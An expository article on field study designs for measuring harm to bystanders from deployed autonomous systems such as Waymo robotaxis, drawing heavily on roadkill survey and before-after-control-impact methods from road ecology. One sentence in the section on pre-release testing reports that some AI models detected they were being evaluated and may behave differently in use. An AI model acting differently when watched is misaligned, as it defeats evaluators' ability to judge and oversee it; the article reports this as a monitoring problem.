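# Measuring harm to bystanders from deployed autonomous systems: field study designs

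## Harm to bystanders and why it is hard to count

Driverless cars, robotic lawn mowers and software agents sometimes hurt people and animals who never chose to use them. Field studies try to measure that harm once a system is in everyday use, by counting cases on streets, lawns and computer networks and comparing the count with what would probably have happened without the system. Much of the method comes from traffic safety research, and some comes from road ecology, the study of how roads affect wildlife. Road ecologists have long counted dead animals along roads and tried to work out whether a fence or tunnel saved any.

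On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving at 17 mph past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried into the road between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

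The girl was a bystander, or third party, meaning a person or animal affected by a system without being its user, passenger or operator. The passenger who had just left the car was not a bystander, but a cat asleep under a parked robotaxi is. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a whole task without a person directing each step. Waymo's car qualifies because it does all the driving, within limited areas and conditions, and needs no human ready to take over. Cruise control that also steers does not qualify, because the driver must keep watching the road. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation.

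### What tests before release leave out

Developers test these systems heavily before release, and the tests are useful. A company can roll a child-sized dummy out from behind an SUV a thousand times and measure how quickly the car stops. But it cannot learn on a test track how often children run out at morning drop-off, how their parents park, or whether pedestrians take more risks around a car with nobody at the wheel, all of which affect how often the car will need to brake for someone.

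Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, make the same complaint about AI systems in general. Evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for how real use varies, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

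### From a count to a harm rate

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, the collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Whether two is many or few depends on how far the cars had driven. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, hours of mowing or kilometre-years of road (one kilometre watched for one year). A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that a bare count mixes up how a system behaves with how much of it there is.

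The main US source of such counts is the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA cautions in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies need not submit their fleet sizes or mileage, so its published counts do not account for either. Mileage is available for only a few operators, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars. That comparison does not need mileage, but it cannot show which cars crash more often.

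Even an accurate harm rate does not show a system's effect, because bystanders were also harmed before it was deployed. The effect is the difference between the harm rate with the system and the rate there would have been without it, in the same places over the same period. Researchers cannot observe the second rate, so they substitute a benchmark, the harm rate expected without the system. For driverless cars, this is usually the rate for human drivers in the same places. Dividing the rate with the system by the benchmark gives the rate ratio, and a value below 1 means less harm than the benchmark.

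The choice of benchmark can decide whether a crash counts for or against an autonomous system, as the dispute over the Santa Monica crash showed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the girl at under 6 mph and that, by the company's own model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of the car's safety benefit. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model starts too late, when the child comes into view. He argues that a careful driver who saw a school at drop-off time would already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

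Koopman seems right that reaction time is too narrow a test. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But Koopman does not say how many drivers on that street actually slow down. The car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and plenty of people would have driven the same way. A field study avoids some of this argument because it compares the car with the drivers who use the street, both careful and careless.

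Counting involvement also leaves blame out. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of involvement would include the Waymo whether or not it caused the death. A study that counts involvement has to do the same for human drivers, since people are thrown into their path too.

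### Three ways to get the answer wrong

In a hypothetical city, human drivers cover 500 million miles in a year, and the police record 1,500 pedestrians struck, or 3 per million miles. A driverless fleet covers 2 million miles in the same year and strikes 4 pedestrians, or 2 per million miles. The rate ratio is 2/3, about 0.67, and the operator announces that its cars hit a third fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

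Now suppose the fleet works only in the suburbs. Human drivers cover 400 million miles there and hit 600 pedestrians, while in the crowded center they cover 100 million miles and hit 900. The suburban benchmark is therefore 1.5 pedestrians hit per million miles, half the citywide figure. The fleet's rate ratio against the suburban benchmark is 2 divided by 1.5, or 1.33, so the cars appear to hit a third more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. The operator's first figure was distorted by confounding, which is a difference in outcome caused by something that varies along with the system rather than by the system itself. Here the confounder was location, but time of day, weather or the type of road could have the same effect. A fleet that worked only in the center would have looked worse than it was against the citywide benchmark.

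Matching places helps, but it cannot fully rule out other differences between them. For studies of how roads affect wildlife, *The Rauischholzhausen Agenda for Road Ecology* (Roedenbeck, Fahrig and colleagues, 2007) explains that comparing places with and without a road is valid only if the two groups would have been identical without the road. Data from after the road opened cannot test that. The paper therefore favors before-after-control-impact studies, which also measure both groups before the road opens.

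The figure of 1.33 is still wrong if the two sides count differently. Suppose the fleet's sensors catch every contact with a pedestrian, while the police hear of only half the pedestrians whom human drivers strike. Detection probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the data, and here it is 1 for the fleet and 0.5 for everyone else. Human drivers in the suburbs really strike 3 pedestrians per million miles, not 1.5, and the rate ratio returns to 0.67. In general:

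recorded rate ratio = true rate ratio × (detection probability with the system ÷ detection probability for the benchmark)

In the example, that is 0.67 × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 1.33. The operator's announcement was correct only because two errors of the same size happened to cancel.

Records of harm to bystanders are incomplete and uneven. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. Records of harm to animals are worse. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports that the city's animal control agency received no report of the collision until the next day and could not confirm accounts that a vet had put the dog down. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report within five days when a "vulnerable road user" is struck, even if the injury is slight, but its definition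 covers only persons, so hitting a dog does not trigger this requirement.

The remaining problem is the small number of events. If the corrected benchmark of 3 per million miles is exactly right, a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would strike 6 pedestrians in 2 million miles on average, but the count would vary from year to year. If strikes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events is *m*<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−*m*</sup>/*k*! when the average is *m*. With an average of 6, there would be exactly 4 strikes in about 13% of years, and 4 or fewer in about 29%. So a fleet no safer than the human drivers would do as well as this one, or better, in more than one year out of four.

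A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range of true values that the data do not rule out. The procedure for building a 95% interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time over many repeated studies. For a count of 4, the interval for the underlying average runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing by the 6 strikes expected gives a rate ratio between 0.18 and 1.7, so the fleet might be preventing about four fifths of the expected pedestrian strikes or causing 70% more than expected.

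Ten times the mileage at the same rates, with 40 strikes against 60 expected, would narrow the interval to about 0.48 to 0.91, which no longer includes 1. But the interval accounts only for chance, so even a very large study can give a precise but wrong estimate if the fleet drives in easier places or the police miss half the injuries. The interval may also understate the variation due to chance, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and one fault can produce a cluster of harms. Counts may then be overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

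### Why roadkill is a useful model

Road ecologists faced all of these difficulties long before robotaxis. Animals cannot report being hit, their deaths are thinly scattered along thousands of kilometres of road, and many carcasses disappear before a surveyor arrives. Road agencies also put fences where the most animals have died rather than at random, and a site picked after an unusually bad year will tend to improve with or without a fence. Measuring harm to animals from autonomous machines is nearly the same problem.

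Road ecologists have also been frank about the limits of their studies. Roedenbeck and colleagues rank study designs by how strongly they support a causal conclusion. They favor studies planned before the road changes, because data not collected beforehand may be impossible to recover. They also list the ways people extrapolate from a study to a decision: from one site to another, from a short period to a long one, from one species to others, and from what was measured to what matters. For instance, a count of dead animals does not show whether the population is shrinking, since more births may make up the loss. Similarly, a count of crash reports does not show how many people were injured. Roedenbeck and colleagues argue that when even the best feasible design is weak, decision makers must not wait for stronger evidence before using what they have, which seems sound for robots as well.

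Public complaints make harm to bystanders more likely to be detected, but unevenly. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Someone filed a complaint with the city's 311 line the next day, according to The Star's *San Francisco mourns cat killed by Waymo self-driving car* (2025). Anyone who witnesses a safety problem with an automated vehicle can also report it to NHTSA. But people are more likely to report the death of a popular cat outside a busy shop than that of a stray in an empty street at 3 a.m.

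Autonomous systems also record logs. A deer carcass comes with no video of the collision, whereas the investigators in Santa Monica had footage from the car and the school. But the operator holds the logs. Waymo first said that KitKat had "darted" under its car as the car was pulling away. Footage from the shop's cameras, described by Mission Local (2025), showed that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds while a woman crouched beside it, trying to coax the cat out. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's request for the onboard video. Lin and colleagues describe the general problem that the organization with the fullest evidence often has a stake in the result.

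Finally, software changes much faster than roads do. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that the agency found most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. The fix did not end the problem. Whether it reduced the problem is harder to tell, because the cars may have driven near school buses far more in the year after the fix than in the months before it. And once the whole fleet has the new software, no cars run the old version for comparison.

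## What roadkill surveys find and what they miss

Deaths along a road are easier to track than harm from a fleet whose software keeps changing, because a road stays much the same for years. In a roadkill survey, an observer travels a fixed route at a set interval and records each dead animal they see, usually with its species, position and date. To avoid counting a carcass twice, the observer removes it, marks it or notes its position precisely enough to recognize it next time.

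Roadkill surveys differ widely in how often observers visit and how fast they travel. Eberhardt, Mitchell and Fahrig (2013), in *Road Kill Hotspots Do Not Effectively Indicate Mitigation Locations*, cycled a 37 km parkway in Ontario on 80 mornings between April and October 2008 and counted 6,682 dead animals, of which 5,468 were frogs and toads. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Carcass Persistence and Detectability*, drove 114 km of road around Brasília at about 50 km/h on five consecutive days each month for two years. The data in Sullivan, Vattiato and Niebuhr (2026), *A versatile survey method for repeatedly monitoring individual road-kill*, come from 1,652 trips by one man between Christchurch and Lincoln in New Zealand, almost all by bicycle. Driving covers the most road, and walking usually limits a team to short stretches.

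A death gets into the record only if it passes three filters. The animal has to die within the strip that the observer searches, the carcass has to be there when the observer comes, and the observer has to see it. The chances of passing are the location, persistence and observation probabilities, each worked out among the animals that passed the filter before. Their product is the detection probability, so:

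deaths = carcasses found ÷ (location probability × persistence probability × observation probability)

If 60% of the animals killed die within the strip, 65% of their carcasses last until the survey, and the observer sees 70% of those, the detection probability is 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.27. An observer who finds 30 carcasses would then estimate about 110 deaths. Researchers can't estimate any of the three probabilities from a single count of carcasses, so they have had to measure each in other ways.

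### Animals that die out of sight

Where a struck animal ends up is the hardest thing to study, because someone has to watch the collision. Doñana Biological Station's *One out of three roadkilled animals goes undetected by science* (2024) describes 150 collisions that researchers at the Spanish institute had either caused by accident or seen while driving, stopping each time to find out what became of the animal. Almost 40% of the animals did not end up on the pavement. Larger mammals such as carnivores and deer tended to get away and die of their injuries elsewhere. Songbirds and bats tended to bounce off the road or be carried away in the car's radiator grille. Crash statistics similarly miss a pedestrian who gets up, walks home and never calls the police.

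Lee (2021), in *Developing a correction factor to apply to animal–vehicle collision data*, estimated how many large mammals leave the road after being hit and die where maintenance crews don't see them. Crews on Highway 3 in the Canadian Rockies drove the road twice every weekday and recorded the carcasses they cleared. From 2014 to 2018, 20 volunteers also searched three sites about once a week, walking 1 km lines that ran parallel to the highway, 50 m apart, and looking up to 10 m to either side. Lee added the two counts together and divided the sum by the crews' count. This gave a correction factor of 2.8 (± 0.74), or almost two carcasses that the crews missed for every one they recorded.

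The factor could be too low, because volunteers did not search the ground between their strips and an animal may have walked farther than the last line. It could also be too high, if any deer on those lines died of something other than a car.

### Carcasses that disappear

Suppose animals die at an even rate around the clock, an observer comes by every 24 hours, and carcasses disappear at a steady rate with a half-life of *h* hours, meaning that half are gone after *h* hours. A carcass that has lain on the road for *a* hours is still there with probability 2<sup>−*a*/*h*</sup>. Averaging over all ages from 0 to 24 hours gives the share that the observer could still find:

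share remaining = *h* ÷ (24 × ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−24/*h*</sup>)

If carcasses have a half-life of 30 minutes, about 3% of the animals killed since the last visit are still there, compared with about 65% if the half-life is 18 hours.

*Traffic and weather influence on small wildlife carcass persistence time on roads* describes a French field trial in which researchers put dead songbirds and amphibians on stretches of road and checked them every two hours. Half of the birds disappeared in less than 30 minutes, though this figure is rough because it is shorter than the gap between checks. The time for half of the amphibians to disappear ranged from 1 to 18 hours, depending on the traffic. The researchers also surveyed a road three hours after the common toads' migration window had closed, and found that a survey at that hour underestimates deaths by half.

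Earlier research had put the median persistence time for small carcasses like these at 24 hours, according to the description of the trial's dataset, *Carcass persistence time of small wildlife on roads* (2023). Based on that figure, an ecologist would expect 72% of the birds killed in a day to still be on the road at a daily survey. If the true share is 3%, an estimate of deaths that assumes 72% is 24 times too low.

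Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure persistence. Some put out carcasses and time their disappearance, as the French team did. Others track carcasses they find during regular surveys. If half of all dead birds vanished within minutes and the other half lasted a week, an observer who came once a day would find almost none of the short-lived ones and conclude that dead birds last a week. *Experimental and Simulated Approaches to Roadkill Persistence* (2025) compared the two methods in a simulation and with field data, and tracking found carcasses gave longer persistence times in both.

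Two of the surveys above probably overestimate how long carcasses last after death, because they tracked only carcasses that had already lasted long enough for someone to find them. Santos and colleagues followed 532 carcasses and found that 43% lasted a day and 7% lasted four days. Eberhardt and colleagues went back to a 10 km section after 24 hours and found 37% of the carcasses they had recorded there.

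Eberhardt and colleagues then divided their 6,682 carcasses by 0.37 and got about 18,000 deaths on the survey days, which they call a worst case. This assumes every carcass was a full day old. If animals died around the clock and carcasses disappeared at a steady rate, about 63% of the animals killed in a day would still be there, and the total would be nearer 10,500. The estimate therefore depends heavily on when the animals died.

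How long carcasses last also affects which species seem to die most. Over 12 years Sullivan recorded 731 dead hedgehogs and saw them again 17,067 times, because their tough skins can stay on the asphalt for months, and in one case for more than five years. The 377 dead house sparrows gave only 367 repeat sightings. Birds were about two thirds of the new carcasses but only a third of all the carcasses on the route at any one time, so someone who drove it once would have concluded that it mostly kills mammals. Sullivan and colleagues think the same bias affected New Zealand's largest published survey, which a team carried out by car along the North Island once a decade. If the mix of animals is similar on both islands, that survey detected fewer than 9% of the bird carcasses.

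### Carcasses that observers pass without seeing

Santos and colleagues measured the observation probability by sending two people on foot along 292 randomly chosen 500 m stretches, starting 20 minutes after the survey car passed. The people in the car had seen fewer than 10% of the carcasses, and they did worst with animals under 100 g. After correcting for persistence and observation, the team estimated that 2 to 10 times as many animals had died as it had recorded. Its formula is more complex than the simple product because observers may find a carcass one day that they missed the day before.

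Walkers miss carcasses too, so their counts are an imperfect yardstick. In *A method to estimate actual infrastructure-induced mortality by integrating sampling biases*, Gomez-Peña, D'Amico and colleagues had people walk, cycle and drive the same roads in south-western Spain. Of 650 carcasses, 294 were found only on foot, 134 only by bicycle and one only by car, so the walkers missed at least a fifth. The paper suggests that a cyclist's higher viewpoint makes roadside carcasses easier to spot. Speed also affects how well people spot them. Across all of Sullivan's routes, carcasses lying off the road made up 26% of those he found on foot, 21% of those by bicycle and 8% of those by car.

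What observers expect to see may matter more than how they travel. *What We Miss on the Road* (2025) used stuffed animals placed along roads to compare people who knew they were looking for roadkill with people who did not. The informed group was up to 27 times more likely to notice them, and the uninformed group often missed animals as large as foxes and badgers. This is a problem for databases that depend on passing drivers. When the researchers applied their detection rates and estimates of carcass persistence to a regional database of this kind in France, recorded carcasses came to as little as 0.8–5% of estimated collisions.

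### Getting the probabilities from repeated visits

Trials with stuffed animals and planted carcasses take time, and results from one road may not apply to another. Researchers can instead estimate some of the probabilities from repeated counts on the same road. Suppose two observers walk a stretch ten minutes apart. The first finds 20 carcasses, and the second finds 18, including 14 of the first observer's 20. The second observer's chance of seeing a carcass is then about 14/20, or 0.7, which gives an estimate of about 26 carcasses (18/0.7) on the stretch. This estimate will be too low if some carcasses are hard for everyone to see, because both observers will miss them.

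Capture-recapture extends this over several days. Ecologists developed it for living animals, which they catch, mark, release and try to catch again. Menger, Kindel and Brack (2023), in *Estimating roadkill rates while accounting for carcass detection and persistence*, marked the carcasses of white-eared opossums and of tegus, which are large lizards, on four stretches of road and returned repeatedly to look for them. If an observer sees a marked carcass on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday, the observer missed it on Tuesday. Such gaps are used to estimate the observation probability. The point at which carcasses are no longer seen at all gives persistence, and the rate at which new ones appear gives deaths per kilometre per day.

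The team recorded 447 opossum carcasses 1,501 times and 218 tegu carcasses 511 times. The average chance of seeing a carcass that was present ranged across survey sessions from 0.49 to 0.85 for opossums and from 0.27 to 0.80 for tegus. The chance that a carcass lasted from one visit to the next ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 for opossums and from 0.64 to 0.91 for tegus. Applying a single correction to every session would therefore have been badly wrong for some of them. Marking suits carcasses that last. The team saw each opossum more than three times on average, but a songbird that vanishes within half an hour will rarely be there for a second visit.

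Gonçalves, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially prioritizing mitigation for amphibian roadkills*, estimated how many carcasses observers missed without marking any, since flattened frogs are hard to mark. Two pairs of people walked 50 segments of 100 m in southern Brazil at dawn and dusk for three days, and the second pair recorded only what the first had missed. Each pair had a 69% chance of seeing a carcass, so both pairs together would find about 90%. The team estimated that 136 frogs and toads died per kilometre per day, but it chose the segments because they were wet, so the figure does not describe the roads as a whole.

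Gomez-Peña and colleagues' model is the most complete attempt to combine all three filters. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as data come in. In the model, a random number of animals die, a share of them end up on the road, a share of those carcasses last until the survey, and observers see a share of what is left. The team ran the model on those 650 carcasses, which came from nine 3 km stretches that two observers searched one after the other each month from February to May 2023.

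| Group | Carcasses found per km | Estimated deaths per km | Estimated ÷ found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds (passerines) | 8.04 | 48.92 | 6.1 |
| Lizards | 7.37 | 15.22 | 2.1 |
| Rabbits and hares | 2.67 | 7.00 | 2.6 |
| Small mammals | 1.59 | 7.64 | 4.8 |
| Carnivores | 0.89 | 5.49 | 6.2 |
| Snakes | 0.63 | 8.84 | 14.0 |

These estimates depend heavily on information from outside the survey. Disagreements between two observers about what is on the road can be used to estimate the observation probability, but their counts cannot separate location from persistence, because a bird that bounced into a ditch and a bird that a crow carried off are both missing from the counts. The team therefore took location from the 150 collisions in the Doñana study, and persistence from an earlier study of Mediterranean roads. It then tested the effect of wrong values on simulated data with a known answer.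 The model never corrected bad starting values for location and persistence, and when it started with no information about them, it overestimated deaths enormously.

The accuracy of the songbird figure of 48.92 therefore depends mainly on the persistence value used to calculate it. If songbird carcasses in Spain disappear as fast as they did in the French trial, the figure is probably much too low. Suppose someone on a daily survey finds 10 small birds, with a location probability of 0.6 and an observation probability of 0.7. Under the simple formula, a half-life of 30 minutes implies about 800 deaths, while a half-life of one hour implies about 400. When so few carcasses remain by the time of the survey, a small error in how fast they disappear causes a large error in the estimated number of deaths. For the same reason, finding no birds is very weak evidence that few or none died.

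### When the losses differ

Many uses of roadkill surveys don't require the true total. A road agency can compare raw counts to find out which of two roads has more roadkill, provided that it misses the same share on both, because equal detection probabilities cancel out of the ratio. The smaller counts make the comparison less precise but don't bias it.

Undercounting by a constant factor still matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Lee compared the yearly cost of collisions on each kilometre of Highway 3 with the cost of a fence and an underpass. With the crews' counts, building them made economic sense on 10 km of the 45 km studied. With every count multiplied by 2.8, that rose to 36 km.

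Comparisons of raw counts are misleading when surveys miss different shares of the carcasses, which they usually do. Lee's three sites lie along the same highway, but their site-specific correction factors were 2.4, 3.5 and 2.1. Suppose crews find 10 carcasses at the site with a factor of 3.5 and 15 at the site with a factor of 2.1. The second site's raw count is 50% higher, but the corrected estimates are 35 deaths at the first site and about 32 at the second. If the site factors are right, an agency that used raw counts to decide where to put a fence would choose the wrong site.

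Traffic can produce a larger error. The coefficients that Gonçalves and colleagues report imply that a frog carcass had about a 77% chance of lasting from dusk to dawn on a quiet segment, against about 1% on the busiest segments. If equal numbers of frogs died on both, surveyors at dawn would find most of the carcasses on the quiet road and might call it the hotspot. The size of the difference in persistence is uncertain because, when carcasses aren't marked, it can be hard to distinguish in the model between a carcass that vanished and one that was never there. But the direction makes sense, since more tires pass over each carcass on a busy road.

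The hour of a survey can affect how many carcasses it finds. *Do the numbers and locations of road killed anuran carcasses* reports trials in which birds of prey took 73% of the dead frogs and toads, most of them within a few hours of sunrise. The share depended on the animals' size and species. A team that reaches one site at seven and the next at eleven will therefore see a difference between them that may have nothing to do with traffic. Across studies of the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, amphibians and reptiles have the lowest recorded death rates. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2026) attributes this largely to surveys by car and to small carcasses that disappear quickly. When surveys use suitable methods, amphibians can make up as much as 90% of the deaths recorded on a road.

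Comparisons of one road over time have the same problem. If an agency puts up a fence and in the same year moves its observers from cars to bicycles, the count may rise even though fewer animals die. Correcting each count with its own detection probability removes the error only if someone measured that probability in both periods.

### When few animals are left to kill

An accurate count can also mislead, because it can fall when fewer animals are left to kill. Suppose 1,000 frogs live beside a busy road that kills 40% of them each year, and another 1,000 live beside a quiet road that kills 10%. Breeding adds 15% to the survivors each year, and neither habitat can hold more than 1,000 frogs. In the first year the busy road kills 400 frogs and the quiet road kills 100. By the fifth year only about 230 frogs are left beside the busy road, and it kills about 90 of them, while the quiet road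 still kills 100. The busy road's count has fallen by more than three quarters, but each frog beside it still has a 40% chance of being killed each year.

*When road-kill hotspots do not indicate the best sites for road-kill mitigation* describes a fuller simulation with two populations, one next to heavy traffic and one next to light traffic. The hotspot moved from the busy segment to the quiet one as the busy segment's population shrank, and this could happen even where the quiet segment ran through poorer habitat. The researchers expected the shift to come sooner in more mobile species, but the simulation did not support that. They conclude that hotspots are a reasonable guide to mitigation sites on new roads but can mislead on old ones.

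The Ontario parkway may be a real case of traffic depleting the animals beside a road. Eberhardt and colleagues divided it into six segments carrying about 1,800 to 3,700 vehicles a day, and 79% of the dead frogs and toads lay on the four quietest. Those four segments make up about 62% of the road, but they still had more than twice as many dead frogs and toads per kilometre as the two busiest (184 against 81). The busy segments had at least as much wetland nearby, and when the team allowed for habitat, frog and toad deaths still fell as traffic rose. The team argues that traffic has probably depleted the populations beside the busy end.

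That seems plausible, but the study has no counts of living frogs to confirm it. Heavy traffic also destroys frog carcasses sooner, which could explain the pattern instead, and the team's 24-hour persistence test did not compare busy segments with quiet ones. *Carcass Data* lists several reasons for low carcass numbers, including that animals may avoid a busy road altogether. Eberhardt and colleagues think avoidance is unlikely here, because earlier work in the region found that roads affect frogs mainly by killing them. Birds on the parkway showed the opposite pattern, with more deaths where traffic was heavier, perhaps because new birds soon fly in to replace the dead.

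As a remedy, the simulation paper recommends measuring deaths per animal living near the road rather than deaths per kilometre, so that exposure includes the number of animals that could be hit. This requires surveying live animals as well as dead ones. For amphibians, Gonçalves and colleagues point to two cheap ways to do this: automatic recorders that pick up their calls, and volunteers who monitor their spring migrations.

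## Before-after-control-impact studies of roads

Even with an accurate count of dead animals, road ecologists need a comparison from another time, another place or both to tell whether a fence saved any. A before-after study compares the same stretch of road before and after an agency puts up a fence. A control-impact study compares sites with a fence (impact sites) to similar sites without one (control sites), using only counts made after the fence went up. A before-after-control-impact (BACI) study counts at both kinds of site in both periods and compares the change at the impact sites with the change at the control sites.

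Each design assumes something about what would have happened without the fence. A before-after study assumes that deaths would have stayed level, although a hard winter or heavier traffic could have changed them. A control-impact study assumes that the two groups of sites would have had the same death rate. A BACI study allows the sites to differ from the start and conditions to change over time. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the fence the impact sites would have changed in the same way as the control sites.

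Researchers calculate the BACI effect either by subtracting or by dividing:

difference of differences = (impact after − impact before) − (control after − control before)

ratio of ratios = (impact after ÷ impact before) ÷ (control after ÷ control before)

The difference is the number of collisions the fence added or removed per km of road per year. The ratio is the share of expected collisions that still happened, so 1 means no effect. The ratio is also less sensitive to incomplete counts. If surveyors find half the carcasses at the impact sites and a third at the control sites, the ratio is still correct as long as neither detection rate changes between the before and after periods.

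### Fences on the Trans-Canada Highway

*A before-after-control-impact study of wildlife fencing along a highway* (2022) covers two parts of the Trans-Canada Highway in the Canadian Rockies. In Banff National Park, the researchers compared 17 km of road fenced in the mid-1990s with 17 km that was not. They used collision records from the six years before construction and the six years after it, excluding the three years of construction. At Dead Man's Flats, a more built-up area outside the park, they compared 4 km of fenced road with 6 km of unfenced road, again with six years on either side. The records included 376 collisions with large mammals, mostly elk and deer. The exposure was about 530 kilometre-years, based on the road lengths and periods in the study's methods, although its abstract gives more than 1,000.

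| Collisions per km per year | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced road | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Unfenced road | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Fenced ÷ unfenced | 2.64 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Comparing the fenced road before and after fencing gives an estimated 79% cut in collisions. Comparing it with the control only after fencing, 0.28 against 0.52 collisions per km per year, gives an estimated 46% cut. The BACI estimate is a cut of 80%, or 1.06 fewer collisions per km per year.

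The control-impact estimate is so low because the fences went where collisions were already worst. Before fencing, these stretches had 2.6 times as many collisions per km as the control stretches. Fencing them first was sensible, since collisions there cost society about $69,000 per km per year, against $24,000 on the control stretches, and a fence costs about $60,000 per km. But a fence that prevented 62% of collisions would only have brought the fenced road level with the unfenced road, so a control-impact study would have found that it had no effect.

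The before-after estimate was almost right only because collisions on the unfenced road barely changed. It was less accurate for some individual species. At Dead Man's Flats, collisions with mule deer fell by 60% on the fenced road, but also by 30% on the unfenced road. Collisions on the fenced road were therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 57%, of the number expected from the change on the unfenced road, a cut of 43% rather than 60%. The researchers suggest that elk herds may have been shrinking, animals may have moved differently near the road, or drivers may have responded to new signs.

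The study's correction for the control sites is harder to defend. In the park, collisions with hoofed animals fell by 96% on the fenced road and by 6% on the unfenced road, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a "realized" effectiveness of 90%. But if 6% of collisions would have gone away anyway, the fence prevented nearly all of the other 94%, and the ratio of ratios gives a 96% reduction. At Dead Man's Flats, where collisions on the unfenced road rose, subtraction gave 82%, while the ratio of ratios gives 75%.

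### The regression that estimates the effect

A ratio of ratios takes a minute to work out by hand. Researchers use a regression so that they can put an interval around it and allow for other influences. For counts, the usual starting point is Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected collisions) = log(km of road) + *a* + *b* × fenced + *c* × after + *d* × fenced × after

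Here "fenced" is 1 for the impact stretch and 0 for the control stretch, and "after" is 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one. Because the equation works with logarithms, adding a term multiplies the rate. In the Canadian figures, *e*<sup>*a*</sup> is 0.50, the rate on the control stretch before the fencing. Multiplying 0.50 by *e*<sup>*b*</sup> (2.64) gives the rate on the impact stretch in the same period. Multiplying 0.50 by *e*<sup>*c*</sup> (1.04) gives the later rate on the control stretch.

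All the terms apply to the impact road after the fencing. Without *d*, the model would predict a benchmark of 0.50 × 2.64 × 1.04, or 1.37 collisions per km per year. The observed rate was 0.28, so *e*<sup>*d*</sup> is 0.28 ÷ 1.37, or 0.20, the ratio of ratios. Statisticians call *d* the interaction term, and if its interval excludes 0, the data are hard to reconcile with a fence that has no effect.

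The offset log(km of road) makes the expected count proportional to the length of road. The Canadian team also let its two areas have different base rates and allowed one year's collisions to resemble the previous year's. It checked for overdispersion and found none. The interaction was statistically significant for elk, both species of deer and hoofed animals as a group.

The team found no significant change for carnivores, possibly because the fences don't stop them. Black bears, which made up about two thirds of the carnivores hit, can climb this kind of fence, and fallen trees and erosion open gaps in it. Another possible reason is that the records held only 31 collisions with carnivores. If those had been spread evenly over the two kinds of road and the two periods, the 95% interval for the ratio of ratios would have run from about a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.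 The study therefore had very little statistical power for carnivores and would probably have failed to detect an effect if the fence had halved the number of bears killed.

### Sites picked after a bad year

Suppose a road agency manages 100 stretches of road, each of which averages five collisions a year over the long run. In any one year, the worst ten will average about nine by chance. If the agency fences those ten and the fences have no effect, the stretches will average about five again the next year, and a before-after comparison would show collisions falling by nearly half. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of sites picked for an unusually bad record to improve without any intervention.

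Control sites don't solve the problem if they are the stretches that the agency did not choose. In this example, the other 90 stretches averaged about 4.5 collisions in the year of the choice, because the worst ten were no longer among them, and they also return to five. The ratio of ratios is then (5 ÷ 9.2) ÷ (5 ÷ 4.5), or about 0.49. A BACI study therefore estimates that the useless fence cut collisions by 51%, which is slightly further from the true effect of zero than the before-after estimate.

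Choosing stretches from a longer record reduces the false improvement. If the agency had used six years of data, its ten stretches would have averaged about 6.6 collisions a year, and the false improvement would have been about a quarter. Excluding the years used to choose the stretches from the "before" period is better still. An agency can also list bad stretches and choose at random which to fence first, so that both groups would improve by the same amount without fences.

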